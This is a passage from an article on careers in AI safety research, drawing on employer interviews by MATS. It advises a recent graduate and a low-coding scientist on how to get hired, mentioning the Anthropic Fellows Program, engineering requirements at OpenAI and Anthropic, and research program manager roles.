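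His best option is probably a program that lets a respected researcher watch him work. The Anthropic Fellows Program offers funding and mentorship to technical people "regardless of previous experience". Some of the employers MATS interviewed suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates, though the candidates would have less finished research to show.

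Employers also told MATS that general praise from a professor is worth little, because every professor calls their students brilliant. They would give much more weight to a detailed assessment of a candidate's taste, speed, communication and independence by an AI safety researcher whose standards they know, so the graduate should ask his mentor for one. Juniors have a reputation for accepting whatever an agent produces, so it would help if the mentor could describe a time when the graduate found a serious fault in an agent's work.

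The third person is a scientist who codes little, such as a psychologist who is good at designing experiments. If employers' forecasts are right, demand is moving toward people like her. OpenAI lists cognitive science among the fields it accepts. But for now OpenAI and Anthropic both also expect strong engineering skills, and Anthropic would interview her in Python. She may therefore not be hired, even if an agent that can write all her code makes her a productive researcher.

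To do good alignment work, she needs to read code well enough to check her own experiments, but she doesn't need to become a fast programmer. An able scientist could perhaps learn this in a few months, although that is a guess. Until then, she could work with an engineer or with a team like AE Studio's, which carries out other researchers' ideas. She could also consider universities, which in 2024 rated Connectors more highly than AI companies or small safety groups did.

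If she has run a laboratory, she may be more employable as an Amplifier. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS called Amplifiers the "low hanging fruit" for anyone trying to expand the field. In November 2026, OpenAI was advertising three research program manager jobs, in safety systems, safety measurement and frontier assurance. These jobs would probably use her experience of running studies more than her ability to write code.
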